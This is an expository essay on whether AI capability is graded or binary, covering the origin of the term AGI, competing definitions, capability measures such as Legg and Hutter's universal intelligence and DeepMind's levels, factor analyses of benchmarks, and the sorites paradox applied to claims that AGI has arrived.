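# Graded and binary views of AI capability, and the argument from narrow AI to general AI

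## The terms and the two claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) usually means an AI system that can do about the full range of human cognitive tasks at about human level or better, though researchers disagree over the exact definition. People mostly speak of AGI as something that will arrive one day, as though a machine either has it or lacks it. But most measurements of AI are matters of degree, such as the percentage of problems a system solves or the length of the jobs it can finish.

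Two claims about AGI often appear together. The first is that AI capability is better understood as a continuum than as a yes-or-no threshold. The second is that fully general AI is possible, or even likely, because narrower systems already exist. Neither claim implies the other. Someone who thinks capability varies smoothly can still doubt that machines will ever match the full range of human abilities, and someone who thinks general intelligence is all-or-nothing can still expect machines to have it soon.

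### Capability and generality

A task is a piece of work with some standard of success, such as translating a letter or winning a game of chess. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Capability is how well a system performs a task or set of tasks under stated conditions.

"Human level at mathematics" means little unless we know which humans are meant, what tools they have and how much time they get. A commenter on Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) pointed out that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without them, and more capable still with mathematical software. Todd similarly argues that beating people picked at random is not very interesting, because employers hire specialists.

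Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can do, including tasks that nobody built it for. Todd, following a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind, treats capability and generality as separate scales. A bad chess program is narrow and weak, while Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, is narrow and strong. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, is perhaps general and weak.

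Deep Blue is the clearest example of narrow AI, meaning a system that is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. It could not have played draughts unless IBM's engineers had written it another program. A clear example of general AI is harder to give because every proposed machine is disputed, including the systems that some people in 2026 call AGI. People are the uncontested example of general ability. In Todd's illustration, a person can learn to catch a ball, do maths and sell hot cakes. Large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text, are much more general than Deep Blue because the same model can draft a letter and write a computer program.

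A high benchmark score is evidence of capability on the benchmark's tasks, but it is evidence of generality only if we also assume that the score goes along with other abilities. When a person passes the bar exam, we can assume a lot about what else they can do. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warns in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that the same assumption may fail for a machine with the same score. One reason is that the machine's training data may have included the questions or similar ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked, finds evidence of this contamination across widely used benchmarks.

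### Where the term came from

The founders of AI research wanted to build thinking machines. *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang's online introduction (2007, since updated), reports that the early general-purpose projects failed and that most of the field turned to special-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines then needed a way to distinguish their work from the rest of the field.

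The name "AGI" came from a search for a book title. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin were collecting chapters on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* that he thought this too edgy, since narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2005 according to Goertzel and 2006 according to Wang. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about new technologies and the risk of an arms race.

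An alternative term, "strong AI", already existed, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil used it as the opposite of "narrow AI". In his 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for avoiding it. First, the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", but Deep Blue, a narrow AI, was not weak at chess. Second, the philosopher John Searle had used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines really have minds, not about what they can do.

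AGI began as a term used to contrast one research programme with another. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that it was pejorative. In her view, it arbitrarily divided researchers into those pursuing the real goal and those wasting their time on limited ones, although many of the limited projects later helped to advance machine intelligence.

Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term, treated generality as a matter of degree, although "narrow" and "general" sound like a yes-or-no distinction. He wrote in the same post that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, but that some systems have more generality than others. The vocabulary therefore cannot settle whether general intelligence comes in degrees.

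### What people mean by "general"

Most current definitions of AGI belong to one of three families. The first defines it as AI that matches or beats people at nearly every cognitive task that people do. The second defines it by performance at work, as in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The third defines it by how efficiently a system learns new skills. The jasmi.news essay *agi (disambiguation)*, on the history of these definitions, illustrates this third view with the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by the skill a system acquires relative to its prior knowledge and experience.

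A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other. Suppose a company trains a system, one occupation after another, until it outperforms people at most paid work, but every new occupation requires the same expensive training. The system meets OpenAI's definition but does badly on Chollet's measure. The reverse is true of a system that learns any unfamiliar puzzle from a couple of examples but runs too slowly to do a paid job.

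Definitions of AGI also differ in which tasks they count. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that any choice of tasks depends on somebody's view of what is valuable. A definition based on economic value, for example, treats other kinds of work as less important. Some definitions leave out physical tasks, while the "coffee test", usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make a pot of coffee. According to Mitchell, common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects.

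Another difference, probably the most important for the dispute over degrees, is between what a system can do now and what it could come to do. Wang quotes a 2007 statement he wrote with Goertzel, which defines AGI as a system that "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", rather than one that solves every kind of problem. A newborn child scores zero on every exam but has great potential in this sense. A definition based on present performance would correctly rank the child below a pocket calculator at arithmetic. Even the people who popularised the term have not settled its definition. In their introduction to a volume on the foundations of AGI, Wang and Goertzel treat its precise meaning as one of the things the field has to find out.

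### The graded view and the binary view

On the graded view, systems have more or less general capability, and no particular point marks the start of general intelligence. Wang reports that many researchers consider intelligence a matter of degree, so they think the useful question is how to measure a computer's intelligence, not whether AGI is possible. The jasmi.news essay contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which a country either has or does not have.

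The graded view is compatible with fast or irregular progress, and with abilities that improve at different rates. Many current systems are far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others, a profile that writers on AI often call "jagged". The view does need some way to compare systems that fall short of the human range, and this has been hard to find. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) concluded that tests for human-level AGI may be fairly straightforward, such as whether a robot can graduate from university, but that measures of partial progress are more controversial.

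On the binary view, a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and the difference is one of kind. One natural way to make this precise is through universality, the ability to do everything in a whole class, given enough time and memory. A programmable computer, even a slow and cheap one, can run any program its owner writes, within the limits of its memory. Adding keys to a pocket calculator makes it more useful, but no number of keys gives it that ability. People who hold the binary view think general intelligence is universal in this sense, where the class is everything that a mind can learn, understand or explain.

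People who hold the binary view deny that a rising score on a set of tasks shows that a system is getting closer to generality. They can still accept every benchmark result. They can also agree that systems without general intelligence differ enormously in usefulness, and that systems with it differ in speed, memory and knowledge. The 2007 wording about potential is close to the binary view, but Goertzel's remark that some systems are more general than others shows that he did not hold it.

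Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", although both views tend to assume that there is. She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that these abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners, and she connects the two. If she is right, the binary view has no all-or-nothing property to describe, and the graded view works only with several scales instead of one.

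### Degrees, thresholds and lines

Arguments about whether AGI is "a continuum" tend to run together three questions:

- Does general capability vary by degrees?
- Is there a real threshold along it, meaning a point at which a small change in a system brings a large or qualitative change in what it can do?
- Should people draw a stipulated line, meaning a cut-off that they choose for some purpose, such as settling a bet or applying a law?

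Water shows why the answers are independent. Its temperature varies by degrees, but at ordinary pressure there is a real threshold at 100 °C, where a small difference in temperature separates liquid from steam. A safety rule that caps bath water at, say, 48 °C stipulates a line because the plumber needs a specific number. The water does not change abruptly at 48 °C, and the risk of a scald rises with temperature both below and above that point.

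Showing that capability varies by degrees therefore does not show that it has no threshold. Water, for example, warms gradually but still has a boiling point. The usefulness of a dividing line is also no evidence that anything changes there. According to jasmi.news, which cites reporting by The Information, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft placed AGI at the point where OpenAI had systems that could make $100 billion in profits. That may be a good clause for a contract, but presumably nobody thinks that a machine's mind changes at that point.

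Todd's position combines answers to all three questions. He holds that capability and generality are both continuous and that the point at which a system counts as AGI is ultimately arbitrary. He still recommends drawing a line at the human level, because an AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool, whereas one that can do almost everything people do could act as additional labour and carry out AI research itself. The line is stipulated, but his reason for it is partly a claim that there is a threshold in AI's effects on the economy and on research. These effects could jump even if the systems themselves improved in small, regular steps.

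People also mistake stipulated lines for real thresholds. The jasmi.news essay gives an example from climate policy, where 1.5 degrees of warming is now popularly known as a point of no return. The essay notes that there are actually several regional tipping points, and that scientists cannot say exactly where they are.

### What "possible" means

The argument from narrow AI is that since people have already built machines that do some of what human minds do, machines that do all of it are possible, or even likely. The argument's strength depends a great deal on what "possible" means, because the word covers several claims of very different strength.

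A trip from London to Sydney illustrates the differences between logical possibility, physical possibility, practical feasibility and probability. Being in Sydney and not in Sydney at the same moment is logically impossible because it is a contradiction. Arriving a hundredth of a second after departure is logically possible because it involves no contradiction, but it is physically impossible because the traveller would have to outrun light, which the laws of nature rule out. Arriving within an hour is physically possible, since spacecraft in orbit move faster than the trip would require, but it is not practically feasible for someone who has to buy a ticket. Arriving within two days is practically feasible because airlines sell the seats, but it is not probable that any particular Londoner will be in Sydney two days from now.

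For things that people have to bring about, each of these claims implies the weaker ones. Whatever is probable is feasible, and whatever is feasible is allowed by physics and free of contradiction. Moving from a weaker claim to a stronger one always requires further evidence. A working chess program might be good evidence that the laws of nature allow machines to do one kind of thinking, but very poor evidence that anyone will build a general system this century.

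The answer also depends on what "fully general" means. Wang lists several readings. One is a system that can solve all problems, which he calls naive and says no AGI researcher has proposed. No computer could do this, since mathematicians have proved that there are well-defined problems that no program can solve. Another reading is a system that can solve all computable problems. The standard model is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. It is mathematically consistent, but no computer can run it because the calculation it requires is uncomputable. Hutter had to limit running time and program length to get a version that a machine could run even in principle. Most of the current dispute is about a third reading, a system that can solve the problems that humans can solve. Neither obstacle directly rules out such a system, since people solve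 those problems with brains of limited size and speed.

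## Scales of capability and whether they measure one thing

If general capability comes in degrees, it should be possible to measure how much of it a system has. Researchers have proposed several measures, from a mathematical formula that covers every possible agent to a battery of tests like those psychologists give to people. Each measure combines a system's results on many tasks into one rating, and the system's rank can depend on how the measure combines them.

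### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes the most ambitious scale. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and states this definition mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions. Its environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. A player who always guesses "one" does well if the coins are fair, but one who keeps count and notices a bias does well with unfair coins too.

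The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
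- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

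In a toy version with three environments, of 3, 5 and 10 bits, the weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that collects half the reward in the two simpler environments and none in the complex one scores about 0.078. A specialist that collects all the reward in the complex environment and none elsewhere scores about 0.001, roughly one-eightieth as much.

This is why Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, however well it plays chess. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations, because that learner can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Agents that remember more of the past and plan further ahead score higher still, and AIXI has the highest possible score. No point on this scale marks the start of general intelligence, and humans have no special place on it.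 Legg and Hutter are not sure that people would outscore some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the senses.

The main practical drawback is that nobody can compute the score, because no program can work out K(μ) in general. The weights are also a problem because, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex. One hundred bits is about the amount of information in a dozen typed characters. Running a hospital is presumably far more complex, so an agent's skill at it would hardly affect its universal intelligence.

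A deeper objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable languages. But the length is in an exponent, so a change of 20 bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by about a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that for any strategy a computer can follow, there is a language that gives enormous weight to an environment where any departure from the strategy brings zero reward forever. Measured with that language, the strategy scores close to the maximum, however stupid it seems. AIXI can score close to the minimum when measured with a language other than its own. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

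The natural reply is that nobody would choose such a contrived language. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) presents a practical test that draws random programs from a very simple language. The results were qualitatively the same after several minor changes to the language, though the paper acknowledges that this is a single data point because it tried only one basic language. I think the reply makes the formula usable as a rough test but does not provide a uniquely correct scale, because there is no agreed way to decide which language is the natural one.

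### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues, 2023) takes a more practical approach. It presents the Google DeepMind framework that Todd follows, which rates a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks where it reaches a given performance. The table shows the paper's cut-offs and where it placed the systems of the time.

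| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with humans in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems, such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; the best language models on some tasks | None yet |
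| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

From Level 2 upwards, the scale compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is judged only against that of people fluent in English. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and its level is the one it reaches on most of them. Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models of September 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple programming. They rated the models "Emerging AGI" overall because they were only Emerging on most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

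The percentile cutoffs are stipulated. Presumably nothing abrupt happens inside a system as it moves from the 89th percentile to the 90th. Morris and colleagues suggest that Competent AGI may bring rapid social change, but this is a claim about the system's effects, much like Todd's.

The rule about "most" tasks can also turn a modest change in a system into a large change in its rating. Suppose a test has ten tasks and "most" means at least six. A system at the 99th percentile on six tasks and the 10th percentile on the other four counts as Exceptional. If it falls to the 10th percentile on one of those six, it no longer qualifies even as Competent.

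The table has six rows for performance but only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees too, and that we need to know how general a system is to forecast its impact. Above a zero level for systems that cannot do anything, they propose five levels:

- G.1: the system masters one specific task, such as a single game. AlphaGo is their example.
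- G.2: it masters a closely related set of tasks. They place Waymo's self-driving car here.
- G.3: it works across several domains that need different cognitive abilities. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at this level.
- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do the full set of human cognitive tasks in all domains.

The objection applies to the table more than to the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower. The five levels are also rather coarse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, effect on the world and complexity of goals, but give them the same rating for generality. Whether a system covers "the majority" of domains also depends on how we count them. Someone who counts translation, summarising and letter-writing as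 three domains will find language models more general than someone who counts them as one.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as reasoning divided into many narrower ones. The theory comes from more than a century of research into which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The paper defines an AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as wide-ranging and skilled as that of a well-educated adult, and uses the theory to make this definition testable.

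They test ten broad abilities and give each a maximum of ten percentage points. The total is simply the sum.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
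| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability's points among narrower skills. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. They weight the ten abilities equally to give priority to breadth. They leave out physical skills and do not claim that the score predicts how much work a system could automate.

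The remaining 43 points may be harder to earn than the first 57, so a score of 57% does not mean that a little over half the time or effort needed to reach AGI is behind us. The zeros for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience, are especially important because a system could reach 90% without that ability. It would then resemble a well-educated adult who could not remember what happened yesterday, and most people would not call that nine-tenths of a normal mind.

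### How the rule for combining scores changes the ranking

Suppose we test two systems on ten abilities, each scored out of 100. System A scores 60 on all ten. System B scores 100 on five and 20 on the other five.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 20 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | About 45 |
| Highest score | 60 | 100 |
| Mean, with B's five best abilities counting double | 60 | About 73 |

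The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. It penalises uneven scores, and a single zero makes the result zero.

Each rule suits some purpose. If a company can give B the work it does well and leave the rest to people, B's weaknesses matter little and its highest scores matter most. If a job fails whenever any of the ten abilities fails, the lowest score is a better guide. Taking an ordinary mean assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, which is sometimes true but can be badly wrong.

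The choice of rule greatly affects the results for real systems. The sum of the scores more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the lowest score and the geometric mean stayed at zero because neither model earned any points for long-term memory storage.

### Whether one factor explains the scores

None of this would matter much if abilities were always strongly correlated, because profiles like B's would be rare and any sensible average would rank systems in nearly the same order. We can check whether abilities are correlated in this way.

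In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single variable, general intelligence, or *g*, explained the pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looks for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

He uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the tests that captures the most variation among the test-takers. This combination, called the first component, would capture about 20% of the variation if the five tests were unrelated and all of it if they were perfectly correlated. In human testing it typically captures 40–60%.

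Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half the possible scores are missing, so his main analysis uses the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first component accounts for 90% of the variation in these scores. In a wider comparison of eight benchmarks, every pair is positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82.

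Part of this correlation comes from progress over time. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations even if models from the same period have quite different strengths. When Krakauer removes the trend over time, the first component still captures 77% of the variance. That is above the human figure, but models are not independent test-takers as people are. Their developers train them on overlapping text and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks, which could produce a common factor in the results without a common ability in the models.

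The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the later decline in the share of variation captured by the first component. On the five benchmarks, that share was 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, it fell from 92% to 80%, and then to 64% for models released after that. His explanation is that the laboratories at first took the same approach, using larger models and more data, and later diverged as they developed specialised programming models, step-by-step reasoning and tool use.

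He also reports that after he subtracts the first component, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks have negative correlations, and the average correlation is −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models trade one ability against another. But the subtraction alone would produce almost exactly that average. The first component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so each model's five remaining scores add up to roughly zero. Five such scores, if they vary by similar amounts, have an average correlation of −0.25 whatever the models are like. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming, and the subtraction does not by itself produce those particular pairings.

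Krakauer's own appendix gives the best reason to doubt the "fall." He shuffled the scores 10,000 times to see how large a component chance alone would produce. The first component passed this test in all seven analyses, and a second passed in none. The 64% figure comes from only four models, too few for the test. A ceiling effect is also possible, because average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two earlier periods, and benchmarks distinguish less well between models as scores approach the maximum. So there is good evidence for a strong common factor in these tests, but only suggestive evidence that it has weakened.

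Even a strong factor would not show that a system has every ability. Factor analysis works on differences between test-takers, so an ability on which every model scores zero does not affect the result. If Krakauer had added a test of long-term memory storage on which all his models scored zero, it would have given his method no differences to analyse. His core benchmarks also leave out sight, hearing and physical skill.

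### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think the search for a single scale is misguided. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), they distinguish "familiar intelligence", which has roughly the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, from "strange intelligence", which does not. They expect AI to stay strange, with uneven abilities across domains, and to mix brilliant results with mistakes few humans would make, even within one domain.

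They start with a definition much like Legg and Hutter's, on which a system has general intelligence if it can use information to reach many different goals in many different settings. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no privileged way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. Any single score therefore depends on how someone chose to sort and weight them. One formula may give a system a score of 3.56, but another that is about as plausible will give a very different score.

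Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that using human performance as the standard does not avoid the problem, because it favours the tasks that our species happens to be good at. People cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. They conclude that generality is a matter of degree along very many dimensions, and that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general". They therefore reject both the binary view and any graded view that relies on a single scale.

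Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view affects how we should interpret failures. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. On this view, the mistake shows only that the system has a blind spot, as people do when they fall for optical illusions. If intelligence were a single quantity, a mistake that no human would make might show that the system was far below us. We should be just as careful in interpreting successes, and Mitchell's warning about machines that pass the bar exam applies equally to IQ tests.

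A defender of single scales can accept that the weights are arbitrary but still argue that the scale is useful. A consumer price index depends on which goods its basket includes, but prices often rise so broadly that every reasonable basket shows similar inflation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale loses a lot of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak", and the correlations in Krakauer's data are strong.

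That is a good defence of using single scores to compare language models on written tests. It is much less convincing for comparing a language model with a person or a self-driving car. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories are the kind of profile Chilson and Schwitzgebel have in mind.

### The argument that intelligence is always specialised

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) and deny that even human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we seem general to ourselves only because we cannot see our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. They argue that he is bad at chess compared with an ordinary chess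 program, and that we call him good because other humans are worse.

They add a mathematical argument from the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. They argue that when resources are limited, a system specialized for one kind of task will usually outperform one built for many. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its developers designed and trained it for that purpose. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry could match it.

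Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied to an earlier version of the argument in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two men said that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a general brain need not be good at everything, but must be able to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains can even learn anything computable, and add that with the time and memory people actually have, they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

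Both sides can be right about the facts because they use different standards. People may be able to solve only a negligible share of all possible problems and still be vastly more general than Deep Blue. The specialisation argument therefore counts against the idea that humans are fully general, but it does not show that generality is meaningless or that systems cannot have more or less of it.

The "no free lunch" theorem does not settle the matter either, because it gives equal weight to all possible problems, the vast majority of which have no pattern to learn. Real problems share much structure, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several related tasks can improve performance on each. They also accept that a combined system might match a specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. This concession is significant because a single system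 with many expert parts could still do the full range of human work.

They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. Such a system would be extremely general in the sense used here. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. This is reasonable to measure, but it does not produce a single scale. One system may learn board games quickly and languages slowly, and another may do the reverse, so we would again need to decide how much each skill counts.

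### What "more capable" can mean

The claim that AI capability is a continuum can mean either that capability varies by degree or that all systems can be ranked on a single scale. The evidence that it varies by degree is much stronger than the evidence for a single scale. If there are many scales, we can still say that one system is more capable than another in some cases, but not for every pair of systems.

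One system is most clearly more capable than another when it does at least as well on every ability and better on at least one. It then scores higher on any weighted average that gives every ability some weight. In Hendrycks and colleagues' results, GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on three. Anyone who accepts these individual scores should agree that GPT-5 is more capable on this test, even if they reject the totals of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5.

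Systems A and B do not have this relation, so neither is more capable without some further choice. We could weight the abilities for a particular purpose, or we could count how many reach a pass mark, which is close to how Morris and colleagues define generality. If we count, the result depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 50, A passes on all ten abilities and B on five, so A is more general. Raising the mark to 80 makes B more general, because B still passes on five and A passes on none.

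Single-number measures of progress, such as time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, also depend on such choices. Their trends can be accurate for the tasks they include without being evidence about abilities they leave out.

"Human level" has the same ambiguity. A system can surpass people in mathematics years before it matches them at remembering what happened last week, so it may never resemble a typical human. In Hendrycks and colleagues' score, no ability can earn more than ten points, so a system reaches 100%, and counts as AGI, only when even its weakest ability has full marks. If superhuman mathematics could earn extra points, the same system might reach 100% much earlier without any improvement in its memory.

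## Vague boundaries and the dispute over whether AGI has arrived

If no sharp line separates narrow AI from general AI, it may seem impossible to say whether any machine is general. Philosophers have studied this kind of inference for more than two thousand years, mostly using the example of a heap of sand. The question became topical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived, but the organisation behind one of the model's most impressive test results declined to call it AGI.

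### The heap argument

The sorites paradox is named after the Greek word for heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. It seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap either.

The same argument works with tasks in place of grains:

1. A system that can do only one task is not general.
2. If a system that can do a certain number of tasks is not general, then a system that can do one more task is not general either.
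3. Therefore no system is general, however many tasks it can do.

Suppose that people can do 10,000 tasks. The first premise covers a system that can do one task, and applying the second premise 9,999 times extends the result to a system that can do all 10,000. The argument therefore implies that people are not general either. Even someone who is sure that no machine will ever be general should suspect that the argument is flawed.

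The argument also works in reverse. Suppose a system that can do all 10,000 tasks is general. Taking away one task, such as folding napkins, surely doesn't make it narrow. But after 9,999 such steps the system can only play chess, and by the same reasoning it is still general. The premise that a single task never makes the difference can therefore be used to conclude both that nothing is general and that Deep Blue is, so it is unreliable in either direction.

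The second premise also treats tasks as interchangeable, although learning some tasks makes many others possible. A child who learns to read can then learn from any book. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks language plays this role for machines, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task because a model that masters it can attempt an open-ended set of other tasks. If he is right, one particular ability does make the difference, as believers in a real threshold say. But the heap argument fails even if he is wrong, because it also fails for sand, whose grains are interchangeable.

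The mistake behind the argument is often called the continuum fallacy. It is the inference that two things have no real difference because no sharp line separates them. Noon is day and midnight is night, even though no particular second separates day from night.

People can commit this fallacy about AI in two opposite ways. They can say that "AGI" is meaningless because no exact point marks its beginning, or that today's models are already AGI because they differ from it only by degree. Deep Blue is a counterexample to both, since it differs from a general system by many small steps and is still clearly not one. People can hold the graded view without making either inference, because it allows clear cases at both ends and hard cases in the middle.

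### Three accounts of vagueness

Most philosophers agree that the second premise must be wrong, but they disagree about how. Three of their accounts imply different answers to the question "Is this system AGI?"

Epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson has defended, holds that a vague word has a sharp boundary but that we cannot know where it is. A heap, for example, requires some exact minimum number of grains. That number depends on many small facts about how people use the word, and slightly different usage would have changed it without anybody noticing. On this account, either Astra is AGI or it is not, and people who disagree about it cannot both be right, though they may have no way to find out who is.

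Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, holds that there are many acceptable ways to make a vague word precise. A sentence is true if it is true under all of them, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. "Deep Blue is AGI" is false because no acceptable definition includes a machine that only plays chess. "Astra is AGI" may be neither true nor false. If systems keep improving until one is clearly general, "some system was the first AGI" will be true, because every precise definition picks out a first one. Oddly, though, there may be no system that we can truly call the first.

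Degree theories allow a sentence to be partly true. "This system is general" might be 0.3 true of one model and 0.8 true of another. Each step of the heap argument is then very nearly true, but the tiny errors add up over 9,999 steps. This account suits the graded view well, but it requires a principled way to turn an uneven profile of abilities into one number, which has proved hard to find.

For decades it hardly mattered which account was right. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the problem to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, where the definition matters more the closer one gets. A driver leaving Chicago can head west without deciding whether Santa Cruz counts as part of the Bay Area, but needs a more precise destination near the coast. Similarly, researchers in 2010 could work towards AGI without choosing a definition, because no system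 was close to meeting any of them. By 2026 a system could plausibly meet one definition and fall well short of another.

### The missing reference point in "human level"

The most popular threshold for AGI is "human level". Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this threshold is not definite because it leaves open which people to compare with, which tasks to include, how to combine the results and how much time and equipment to allow. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, he denies that people are general in any formal sense. They do well at conversation, for example, partly because they grew up surrounded by it. He concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition.

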